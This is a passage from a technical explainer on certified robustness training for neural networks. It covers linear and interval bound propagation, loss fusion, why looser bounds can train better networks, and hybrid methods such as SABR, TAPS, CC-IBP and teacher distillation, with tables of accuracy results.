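Some operations multiply two values that can both vary, as happens in a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. If x is at least lₓ and y is at least l_y, then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

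xy ≥ l_y · x + lₓ · y − lₓ · l_y

The same kind of rule allows the library to compute bounds while a network's weights vary.

Forward mode is efficient when few inputs vary, while backward mode is efficient when there are few outputs, as in most classifiers. Backward mode can also give tighter bounds, because it accounts for how later layers combine the neurons before it chooses a line for each one. In the example with two hidden layers, with slope 0 for the lower lines, backward mode gives a lower bound of −42 and forward mode gives −56, which is no better than intervals. Hybrid modes use forward bounds or IBP to bound the hidden neurons, then run backward mode once from the output. The version with IBP extends CROWN-IBP to general graphs, and the paper uses it for certified training.

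The perturbations can also apply to things other than pixels, such as words. In one of the paper's experiments, a Transformer is trained to judge whether film reviews are positive, while an attacker may replace up to six words with synonyms. Since a linear bound is a sum with one term per word, a short dynamic program finds the worst choice of replacements. The hybrid mode gave a certified accuracy of 77.4%, compared with 76.6% for IBP. The best certified accuracy for a Transformer with standard training was 38.7%.

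### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP's backward pass still computes a separate row of coefficients for every class. This is manageable with ten classes, but with 200 or 1,000 it takes too much time and memory. The auto_LiRPA paper introduced loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly and so needs only one row.

The cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of

S = 1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ), summed over all wrong classes i

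An upper bound on S therefore gives an upper bound on the loss. Loss fusion finds one in four steps.

1. Use IBP to find a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each margin.
2. Replace each exp(−mᵢ) with the straight line that meets the curve at lᵢ and uᵢ. The curve is convex, so the line lies above it between these points.
3. Add up the lines. The result is a single linear function of the margins, and hence of the last hidden layer.
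4. Run one backward substitution from this function to the pixels, take its maximum over the ball, and take the logarithm.

The number of classes now affects only the operations near the output, which take little compute. Bounding the loss as a whole can also give a tighter bound, because the usual certified loss may combine minimum margins that occur at different images.

In an example with three classes, the two margins are 1 + t and 1 − t, where t ranges from −1 to 1. Each margin can fall to 0, so the usual certified loss is log(1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.10. But when one margin is 0, the other is 2, so the true worst-case loss is log(1 + 1 + e⁻²), or about 0.76. Loss fusion bounds each exponential from above by the line 1 − 0.432mᵢ. The margins always add up to 2, so t cancels when the two lines are added, and S ≤ 3 − 0.865 = 2.135. The logarithm is again about 0.76, so the bound is exact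 here.

The paper proves that loss fusion is at least as tight as the usual certified loss if both use the same limits for the margins. In practice, loss fusion takes these limits from IBP, while CROWN-IBP computes tighter ones by backward substitution, so the proof does not show which loss is tighter during training.

Without loss fusion, training on linear bounds ran out of memory on all four architectures tested on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With loss fusion, each pass through the data took 163 seconds for CNN-7, compared with 112 for IBP and 57 for standard training. The table gives some of the resulting accuracies, including those for ImageNet64, which has 1,000 classes. WideResNet is a ResNet with more channels per layer.

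| Dataset and radius | Network | Training | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | IBP | 42.05% | 30.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | Loss fusion | 46.29% | 33.38% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | WideResNet | IBP | 26.46% | 14.85% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | WideResNet | Loss fusion | 27.82% | 15.86% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | WideResNet | Loss fusion | 16.23% | 8.73% |

These were the first networks trained on linear bounds for datasets with so many classes. The ImageNet64 network certified 8.73% of images, compared with 6.13% for Gowal and colleagues' IBP network, though the architectures differ. More elaborate architectures did not consistently help. WideResNet did best on TinyImageNet, but on CIFAR-10, WideResNet and two other modern designs had lower certified accuracy than CNN-7.

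Training on linear bounds kept its lead over plain IBP for only a year, until Shi and colleagues' improved IBP training gave higher certified accuracies on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. This suggests that linear bounds had helped mainly by stabilizing the start of training, and that at these radii the tighter bounds were not needed to reach a good final network.

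## Why looser bounds can train better networks

The success of Shi and colleagues' interval training contradicts a simple argument for linear bounds. The argument is that a tighter bound is closer to the worst-case loss, so minimising it should give a network with higher certified accuracy.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) proves a version of this argument. Suppose one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, so that on any network it certifies every image the other does. The tighter relaxation then certifies at least as many images on the weights that are best for the looser one, so its own best result cannot be lower. But the proof concerns only the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find.

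### The evidence against tighter bounds

Jovanović and colleagues compared five relaxations. To measure their tightness, they ran each one on the same normally trained MNIST network, plotted the share of certified images against the radius, and took the area under the curve. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified them with the same one.

Four of the five bounding methods are familiar: intervals, CROWN, Fast-Lin, and CROWN-IBP with only its linear bound in the loss. The fifth, hBox, keeps linear dependencies between neurons but uses plain intervals at unstable ReLUs. The table shows certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and of 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

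| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 74.0% | 86.8% | 40.4% | 52.0% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0% | 83.7% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 70.5% | 75.4% | 41.1% | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 64.2% | 69.8% | 35.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
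| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3% | 70.2% | 30.2% | 31.5% | out of memory |

Intervals, the loosest relaxation, gave a worse result than another relaxation in only one case, by 0.7 points. The hBox row is the most informative, because hBox is provably tighter than intervals and the theorem applies to it directly. It still did worse than intervals on every network, by 17 points on the first, so gradient descent probably reached worse weights. The conclusion was the same with other initialisations, learning rates and optimisers.

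Certifying each network with the relaxation used to train it could have distorted the comparison. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, later used one complete verifier for all networks. With ordinary gradient training, intervals still gave the best results in all four settings, but sometimes narrowly (91.23% against 90.04% for CROWN on MNIST at 0.1). The radius matters too. Jovanović and colleagues tested only large radii, and Zhang and colleagues had already found that linear bounds trained better networks than intervals at 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

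### Bounds that jump

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter relaxations, which they call discontinuity and sensitivity. A network with one neuron and one weight w is enough to show the first:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1

For any w from −1 to 1, the smallest output is 1, because x = −1 turns the ReLU off. Interval bounds give exactly this value. CROWN's lower line switches from slope 0 to slope 1 as w rises past 0, where the upper limit w + 1 becomes further from zero than the lower limit w − 1.

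| w | CROWN's lower bound | Interval bound and true minimum |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

As w increases past zero, CROWN's bound drops from 1 to almost 0, although the true minimum does not change. Just to the left of the drop, the gradient is zero, so the optimiser cannot use it to detect the drop. To the right, following the gradient raises w towards 1, even though a tiny decrease in w would restore the full bound. In a large network, any unstable ReLU can cause such a jump.

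The bounds from hBox jump when a ReLU becomes stable. For example, ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w) is always zero, but hBox bounds the two terms separately while the ReLU is unstable. The lower bound from hBox therefore approaches −2 as w rises to 1, then jumps to 0. Interval bounds have no jumps. Fast-Lin has none either, because its slope, u/(u − l), reaches exactly 1 or 0 when the ReLU becomes stable.

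Fast-Lin's problem is instead sensitivity, and CROWN has both problems. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, an interval bound changes as a piecewise linear function of δ. Fast-Lin's slope is one function of δ divided by another, and later layers multiply and add these fractions. The resulting bound is a ratio of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. This figure is a worst case and ignores the size of the coefficients, but such functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

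The accuracies in the table are consistent with this account but don't prove it, since the relaxations differ in many ways at once. A more controlled experiment deliberately loosened interval bounds. One version widened every interval before a ReLU by a constant ω on each side. The others widened it by a varying amount of at most ω, which kept the intervals tighter but made them jump whenever a bound crossed a grid line. With ω = 2 on the convolutional MNIST network, constant widening, which causes no jumps, gave 73.4% certified accuracy. A coarse grid gave 78.3%, so the slightly tighter intervals helped more than the few jumps hurt. A grid 100 times as fine gave 68.0%, and one 1,000 times as fine gave 11.3%, no better than labeling every image a "one". With ω = 0.01 the grid made hardly any difference, so jumps do harm only if they are both large and frequent.

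Removing the jumps from the existing relaxations did not help either. Fixing CROWN's slope at 1 stops it from switching but creates a new jump where a neuron turns off. Using the same line for neurons that are off removes that jump too, but makes the bounds much looser. Both variants did worse than CROWN, and none of the modifications did better than interval bounds.

### An uneven loss surface

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, studied the loss as a function of the weights. They trained CIFAR-10 networks, raising ε from 0 to 8/255 between the 10th and 130th epochs. During training, they measured how much the loss varied in the direction of each step and how much each gradient differed from the previous one.

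Early in training, the tighter bounds gave lower losses, as expected: 0.85 for Wong and Kolter's bound, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP's linear bound and 1.64 for intervals. By the end, the order had changed, and intervals had the lowest test error (73.19%, against 73.91% and 75.82%). Throughout training, the interval loss varied little along each step, while the other two losses varied widely and their gradients often changed direction.

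Lee and colleagues traced this to the linear function g · x + b with which a relaxation bounds each margin. They proved that the change in the loss gradient from one step to the next is at most a sum of three terms:

- 2ε times the rate at which g changes with the weights,
- a constant times the change in that rate, and
- a constant times the size of the step.

For intervals, g is zero, so only the last term remains. The first term grows with ε, which fits the observation that tight bounds do better at small radii. The theorem alone does not show that interval losses are smoother, because when g is zero the weights affect the bound only through b, and the proof assumes that b changes smoothly. Jovanović and colleagues add that the assumptions fail for CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox, whose bounds are discontinuous.

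The measurements are more persuasive, as is a method that Lee and colleagues based on them. The method keeps bounds about as tight as CROWN-IBP's but chooses the slopes so that g changes less from step to step. Its test error in the same experiment was 70.92%, lower than that of all three existing methods.

### Smoothing the loss

If the uneven surface is the obstacle, smoothing it should let tight bounds win. Balauca and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss at the current weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

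L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + z)], where z is normal noise with standard deviation σ

They proved that this average has no jumps and is differentiable everywhere, as long as the original loss does not grow too fast. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.1, the smoothed CROWN bound is about 0.85 at w = −0.1, 0.54 at 0 and 0.27 at 0.1, so the gradient now reflects the drop. The result is sensitive to σ. On a small CIFAR-10-sized network, σ = 0.00005 removed a false minimum, 0.000001 left it in place, and 0.0005 flattened the surface so much that the true minimum also disappeared.

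Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimated it in two ways. The first, PGPE, needs no gradients. It shifts the weights by a random amount in both directions, compares the two losses, and combines many such comparisons into a weight update. The table gives certified accuracies for a three-layer convolutional network.

| Dataset and radius | Intervals, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | Intervals, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
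|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beat intervals in every row, which supports the explanation. But CROWN with PGPE beat intervals trained with ordinary gradients only at the two small radii, and at 8/255 smoothing did not improve CROWN. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii require stronger regularisation. The PGPE networks also had an advantage because their training started from an adversarially trained network.

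The second method, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted settings of the weights. It only doubles the computation needed for training and can be 40 times as fast as PGPE, but it does not give the gradient of the smoothed loss where the original loss jumps. At w = 0 in the one-neuron example, the average gradient is 0.5, while the slope of the smoothed bound is about −3.5. RGS still gets good results, but the theorem about smoothing cannot fully explain them. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its last column gives the best method that combines interval bounds with attacks.

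| Network | Weights | Intervals | CROWN | CROWN with RGS | Intervals with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 281,000 | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% | 53.81% |
| CNN5, wider | 1.25 million | – | – | 59.34% | 56.36% |
| CNN-7 | 17.2 million | 55.99% | – | – | 63.24% |

On CNN5, CROWN beat intervals by nearly eight points without smoothing, and RGS added less than two more. At this radius, most of the benefit therefore came from the tight bounds. Balauca and colleagues expect tightness to matter more in deeper networks, because the errors of loose bounds grow from layer to layer.

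CROWN's bounds take so long to compute that training CNN-7 with them remains infeasible, and a larger network trained with intervals and attacks still has the highest certified accuracy. PGPE is even slower, but it can use any bound because it needs no gradients. Balauca and colleagues trained a tiny MNIST network with α-CROWN's optimised slopes and certified 85.15% of images, compared with 85.00% for CROWN. They leave open whether jumps, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

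### Training makes the intervals tight

The tightness scores in the paradox came from a normally trained network, but Gowal and colleagues had seen intervals tighten during IBP training. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They define tightness τ as the width of the smallest box that contains all of a network's outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact.

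Without ReLUs, the ratio is easy to calculate. For two layers with matrices W₁ and W₂ and the same radius ε at every input, the radii are

optimal: |W₂W₁|ε, IBP: |W₂||W₁|ε

Computing the optimal box, like backward substitution, involves multiplying the weight matrices before taking absolute values. In the two-neuron network from the earlier examples, the hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Ignoring the ReLUs, the output is 2x₂, with radius 2ε. IBP gives a radius of 4ε, so τ is 2ε/4ε = 0.5.

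The two boxes coincide only if, for each input and each output, the contributions through all the hidden neurons have the same sign, so that none cancel. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition, as do some others. It is still restrictive because, if no weights are zero, two pixels that push one class score in opposite directions must also push every other score in opposite directions. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs remain free, which is 199 out of 10,000 for d = 100. An exactly tight network therefore cannot represent many of the patterns that an ordinary classifier uses.

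Random networks are far from this condition. A sum of n random terms with mixed signs grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n, so τ shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the width of the hidden layer. It is about 0.056 for a width of 500 and falls exponentially with depth. Shi and colleagues' smaller initial weights do not change τ, because they shrink both boxes equally.

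IBP training then raises τ. Mao and colleagues prove for linear networks, under conditions on how the two boxes respond to the weights, that reducing the extra loss from the perturbation never lowers tightness. For ReLU networks they use a local version of τ, computed for very small balls. On a small MNIST network, this local version stayed within 2.2% of the exact value up to a radius of 0.1. The next table compares training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT is an older method that combines attacks with linear relaxations and uses no interval bounds. Its accuracies come from earlier publications.

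| Radius | Training | Tightness | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| 2/255 | COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| 8/255 | COLT | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

This explains much of why looser bounds can train better networks. By the end of training at 8/255, interval bounds are almost exact on the network trained with them, so a tighter relaxation would help little. Natural accuracy is lower, however, because training has removed most cancellation from the network. At 2/255 this loss is unnecessary, since COLT's network is almost a hundred times less tight than the interval-trained one and has higher natural and certified accuracy.

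At 8/255, the IBP network certifies more images, but COLT's classifies more images correctly. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) argues that researchers should compare methods by their whole Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs between certified and standard accuracy, because tuning for a single objective can hide how good a method is.

The same analysis suggests which architectures suit IBP. Adding layers reduces tightness exponentially, so training must regularise more to restore it, while adding width reduces it only gradually. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers at 2/255, the share of training images that IBP certified peaked at seven layers. Widening CNN-7 kept increasing that share, up to 16 times the usual width. On test images, doubling the width raised IBP's certified accuracy only from 55.85% to 56.18% at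 2/255, and lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

### What interval-certifiable networks can represent

Despite the loss of natural accuracy, accurate networks that can be certified with intervals do exist. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region.

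The way a network computes a function makes all the difference. Take a function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two networks that compute it exactly are

ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between −1 and 1, intervals bound the first between −1 and 2, but the second between 0 and 1, which is exact.

To prove the general result, Baader and colleagues cut the function into thin horizontal slices and build each slice from small bumps. A clipping step keeps the interval output of each slice within that slice's height. At most four slices can be imprecise for a given box, so thinner slices make the total error as small as desired. But the bumps sit on a grid over the whole input space, and this grid would be impossibly large for an image with thousands of pixels. The theorem also doesn't include a training method. *Interval Universal Approximation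 for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to a wider class of activation functions.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) then proved an apparently opposite result. Suppose the points −2, 0 and 2 lie on a line, and the middle one belongs to a different class from its neighbours. Each point's region extends halfway to the next point. Some network classifies all three regions correctly, but there is no ReLU network of any shape for which intervals can prove correct classification on every ball inside the regions.

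The two theorems are compatible because the second requires proofs for balls that come arbitrarily close to a border. A continuous output that is positive on one side of the border and negative on the other must pass through zero, so its magnitude falls below any fixed error δ close enough to the border. If the balls extend only 90% of the way to the border, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.1 away from zero on all of them. Baader and colleagues' theorem with δ = 0.05 then guarantees a network that intervals can certify.

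Intervals can fail to certify a network with a single hidden layer even when there is a gap between the balls. Mirman and colleagues show this for points on a line, spaced two apart with alternating classes. Intervals cannot certify a radius of α around every point once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), which is nine points for α = 0.5. Each change of direction in the output needs a ReLU that stays on for all points further along the line. The slopes of these ReLUs cancel in the output but add up in the intervals. Baader and colleagues' construction avoids this by using more layers.

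Mirman and colleagues present their results as explaining the gap between certified and standard accuracy. The three-point theorem only weakly supports this explanation, because it applies only when regions touch. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the balls around different digits usually lie well apart, so the difficulty of finding good weights is a more likely cause of the gap.

The three-point limit also does not apply to linear bounds. The function 1 − |x| classifies the three points correctly, and a network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x between −a and a, intervals give a lower bound of 1 − 2a, which certifies the middle point only for a below 0.5. The linear upper bounds on the two ReLUs are (x + a)/2 and (a − x)/2. They add up to a, so the linear lower bound on the function is 1 − a, its exact minimum. This certifies every radius below 1, and the same calculation is exact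 for off-centre balls. In the outer two regions, both ReLUs are stable and need no approximation. Multi-neuron relaxations that add inequalities to these linear bounds are at least as tight, so they certify the same balls.

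## Losses that combine attacks and bounds

Adversarial training yields few certificates and interval training lowers natural accuracy, so the most successful methods since 2020 use both attacks and bounds. One of them, MTL-IBP, trains on a weighted average of the adversarial and interval losses. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues reached 78.82% natural and 64.41% certified accuracy with it, 11 and 8 points more than they got with plain IBP.

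### An estimate for training and a proof afterwards

The worst-case loss lies between the adversarial and certified losses. A mixture of the two also lies between them, and may be much closer to the worst-case loss than either one is. But the mixture is only an estimate, because it can be lower or higher than the worst-case loss. Even if the mixed loss on a training image is below log 2, the network may misclassify another image in the perturbation ball.

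The certificates are still sound because, after training, a branch-and-bound verifier computes its own bounds from the final weights without using the training loss. A bad training loss can lead to a network with few certificates, but not to a false certificate.

These networks take more work to verify than those trained with intervals alone. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos report that, for the original MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, fast incomplete bounds certified 51.35% of the test images and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, where training relies much more on interval bounds, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

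### COLT and IBP-R

In COLT, which Balunović and Vechev published in 2020, the attack searches a relaxation of a hidden layer's possible outputs instead of the perturbation ball itself. IBP-R, from 2022, matched COLT's good results at small radii with a simpler loss:

L = L_adv + λ · Σ u|l|, summed over all unstable ReLUs

Here l and u are the IBP limits on the ReLU's input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A ReLU with limits of −1 and 3 adds 3 to the sum, which is twice the area of its triangle. Stable ReLUs add nothing, so the penalty favours networks with few unstable ReLUs and small triangles, which leave the verifier fewer cases to split.

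With λ = 0.0002, De Palma obtained 79.55% natural and 60.84% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, averaged over four runs. At 8/255, the best published IBP-R network reaches only 27.55% certified accuracy, well below plain IBP. The penalty tightens the bounds but does not directly raise the lower bound on any margin. This may be why it is not enough at large radii.

### SABR: a small box around an attack

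Müller, Eckert and colleagues introduced SABR in 2023 in *Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need*. SABR uses an attack to choose a small part of the perturbation ball and computes interval bounds for only that part.

1. Run PGD to find a damaging image x_adv in the ball of radius ε around x.
2. Choose a ratio α between 0 and 1. If x_adv is more than (1 − α)ε from x in any pixel value, move it back to that distance. Call the result x_α.
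3. Run IBP on the box of radius αε around x_α. Step 2 ensures that this box lies inside the original ball.

The loss has the usual form, with lower limits that hold only in the small box:

L_SABR = log(1 + Σ exp(−m̲ᵢ)), where m̲ᵢ is the IBP limit of margin i over B_αε(x_α)

The network with two hidden neurons shows the effect of α. At the point (1, 1) with ε = 0.5, its true minimum margin is 0.75 and its IBP lower bound is −0.25. Suppose the attack finds the point (0.5, 0.5), where the margin reaches its minimum. With α = 0.2, the small box has radius 0.1 and centre (0.6, 0.6). The sum of the inputs then lies between 1 and 1.4 and their difference between −0.2 and 0.2, so the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.55. In general, the bound is 0.75 − α, which falls from the true minimum at α = 0 to the IBP bound at α = 1.

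A box with α = 0.1 is a tenth as wide as the ball in each dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the box fills 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the ball's volume, and the training loss does not cover the rest. The method can work because the box is placed around the most damaging point the attack found, and because narrow intervals accumulate less error from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255. At 2/255, the original SABR also multiplied the intervals by a constant below 1 at each ReLU, which narrowed them further.

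### TAPS: bounds first, then an attack

TAPS, also from 2023, cuts the network in two. IBP computes a box H that contains every output the first part can produce for images in the ball. A separate PGD attack for each wrong class i then searches this box for a vector vᵢ that makes the margin small. If mᵢ(v) is the margin that the second part computes from v, the loss is

L_TAPS = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ(vᵢ))), with every vᵢ in H

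The box H can make the loss too high because it contains vectors that no permitted image produces, while the attack can make the loss too low because it may miss the worst vector. In the two-neuron network, a cut after the first linear layer gives a box in which the sum and the difference of the inputs can both equal 1. No permitted input produces this pair, but an attack on the second part could find it and give a margin of −0.25. Mao and colleagues explain that the two errors partly cancel in deep networks.

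De Palma describes TAPS as a refinement of COLT because it connects the gradients of the attack with those of the bounds. Training can then adjust the first part of the network to make the box less harmful to the second. STAPS, a variant, starts from SABR's small box instead of the full ball. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured 74.44% natural and 61.27% certified accuracy for TAPS, and 77.05% and 64.21% for STAPS.

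### CC-IBP and MTL-IBP

In 2024, De Palma and five co-authors gave a general description of such losses in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. They call a loss expressive if it has a parameter α with these properties:

- At α = 0 it equals the adversarial loss, and at α = 1 the certified loss.
- In between, it rises continuously with α and never leaves the range between the two.

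SABR's loss meets this definition, but IBP-R's does not, because no value of λ turns it into the certified loss. The definition also allows much simpler losses. CC-IBP mixes the margins and then computes the loss:

mᵢ(α) = (1 − α) · mᵢ(x_adv) + α · m̲ᵢ, L_CC = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ(α)))

Here m̲ᵢ is the IBP limit over the whole ball. MTL-IBP computes both losses first and then mixes them:

L_MTL = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_cert

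To compare the two, we can use a hypothetical image with two wrong classes. The margins at the attacked image are 2 and 3, and their IBP lower bounds are −10 and −6.

| α | Mixed margins | CC-IBP loss | MTL-IBP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 and 3.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 1.88 and 2.91 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 and 2.10 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | −4.00 and −1.50 | 4.10 | 5.09 |
| 1 | −10.00 and −6.00 | 10.02 | 10.02 |

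The very loose interval bounds hardly change the CC-IBP loss when α = 0.01, so training can still focus on the attacked image, but they dominate the loss when α = 0.5. The MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP loss, because cross-entropy is convex in the margins.

The losses also differ in how strongly they act on the intervals. If training raised the limit of −10 slightly, then at α = 0.01 the MTL-IBP loss would fall at a rate of about 0.0098 per unit, and the CC-IBP loss at about 0.0013. The effect shrinks in CC-IBP when the mixed margin is already large, but not in MTL-IBP. This fits De Palma's choice of a smaller α for MTL-IBP than for CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (0.004 against 0.01) and on TinyImageNet (0.002 against 0.003). At 8/255 he uses 0.5 for both.

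The attack can be weak. De Palma uses a single step in most settings. Mao and colleagues suggest this is enough because, after certified training, few neurons switch on or off within the ball around an image, which makes the loss there smoother and easier to search. But at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma uses eight steps and searches a ball 2.1 times as wide as the one being certified. The attacked image can then lie outside the permitted ball, so the "adversarial loss" in the formula is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

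The best α has to be found by trial. As α falls, natural accuracy and accuracy under attack rise. Using a related loss on TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues found that certified accuracy also rises at first, but drops sharply once the intervals have too little influence. The best α depends on the radius. In Mao and colleagues' tests at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to zero. At large radii, they found no such clear pattern.

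### Learning features from a robust teacher

De Palma's 2026 method adds an adversarially trained teacher to these losses. He trains the student network with the CC-IBP loss and also brings its features closer to the teacher's. The features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, 512 numbers per image in most of his networks.

The ideal penalty would be the largest squared distance between the student's features at any image in the ball and the teacher's features t at the original image. This is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, so De Palma approximates it in the same way as CC-IBP. Let hⱼ(x_adv) be the student's feature j at the attacked image, and let h̲ⱼ and h̄ⱼ be its IBP limits. The mixed limits are

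aⱼ = (1 − α) · hⱼ(x_adv) + α · h̲ⱼ, bⱼ = (1 − α) · hⱼ(x_adv) + α · h̄ⱼ

and the feature loss adds up the squared distance from tⱼ to the further of the two:

R = Σⱼ max{(aⱼ − tⱼ)², (bⱼ − tⱼ)²}

The complete loss is L_CC + βR, where β is 5 divided by the number of features. Suppose a student's feature is 1 at the attacked image, IBP bounds it between 0 and 5, and the teacher's feature is 1.5. With α = 0.01, the mixed limits are 0.99 and 1.04, and the feature adds 0.26 to R. With α = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 3, and the feature adds 2.25. A small α thus trains the student to match the teacher at the attacked image, and a large α also trains it to narrow its intervals.

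The feature loss fits CC-IBP closely because, as De Palma proves, applying the last layer to the mixed limits, with aⱼ for positive weights and bⱼ for negative ones, gives exactly the mixed margins in CC-IBP. He calls the method CC-Dist. He trained six networks for each setting, and the table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Natural | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
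|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 ± 0.15% | 70.62 ± 0.17% | 64.43 ± 0.24% |
| | CC-IBP | 79.83 ± 0.29% | 69.03 ± 0.31% | 63.51 ± 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 ± 0.25% | 36.40 ± 0.35% | 35.05 ± 0.50% |
| | CC-IBP | 54.13 ± 0.32% | 36.06 ± 0.42% | 34.89 ± 0.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 ± 0.21% | 32.30 ± 0.07% | 27.61 ± 0.21% |
| | CC-IBP | 41.31 ± 0.40% | 30.00 ± 0.25% | 26.45 ± 0.24% |
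| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 ± 0.94% | 18.35 ± 0.69% | 14.12 ± 0.19% |
| | CC-IBP | 26.41 ± 0.95% | 16.75 ± 0.52% | 13.56 ± 0.15% |

Natural accuracy rises in all four settings. Certified accuracy rises by about half a point to just over one point at the small radii, but the gain of 0.16 points at 8/255 is well within the error. Similar feature losses for SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R raised natural accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. De Palma found no significant improvement for SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255. The teacher also has to be robust, since teachers with standard training produced worse students.

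Distillation accounts for only part of De Palma's lead over earlier publications. On TinyImageNet, the best network in the expressive-losses paper had 38.71% natural and 26.18% certified accuracy. De Palma got 41.28% and 26.53% from CC-IBP without a teacher, mainly by lowering α. Adding the teacher raised these to 43.78% and 27.88%. About half the increase in natural accuracy came from better tuning.

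### Learning class probabilities instead

In June 2026, Melis and colleagues proposed AD-CERT, in which the student imitates the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · KL(P_t(x) ‖ P_s(x_adv)) + α · L_cert

P_t(x) stands for the teacher's probabilities on the original image and P_s(x_adv) for the student's on the attacked one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first and is zero when they agree. The teacher does not affect the interval part of the loss.

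The new term replaces the adversarial loss, which keeps falling as the margins grow. The divergence is instead smallest at a finite margin, the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's two probabilities. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student's target margin is log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with interval bounds. Their loss is not expressive in the strict sense, because at α = 0 it no longer equals the adversarial loss.

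The student has to be trained on attacked images for distillation to work. In a CIFAR-10 test at 2/255 without interval bounds, a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on clean images had 89.89% natural accuracy but only 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. When trained on attacked images, the student reached 73.62% under AutoAttack.

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with De Palma's published results and retrained CC-Dist in their own software. Each entry gives natural and certified accuracy.

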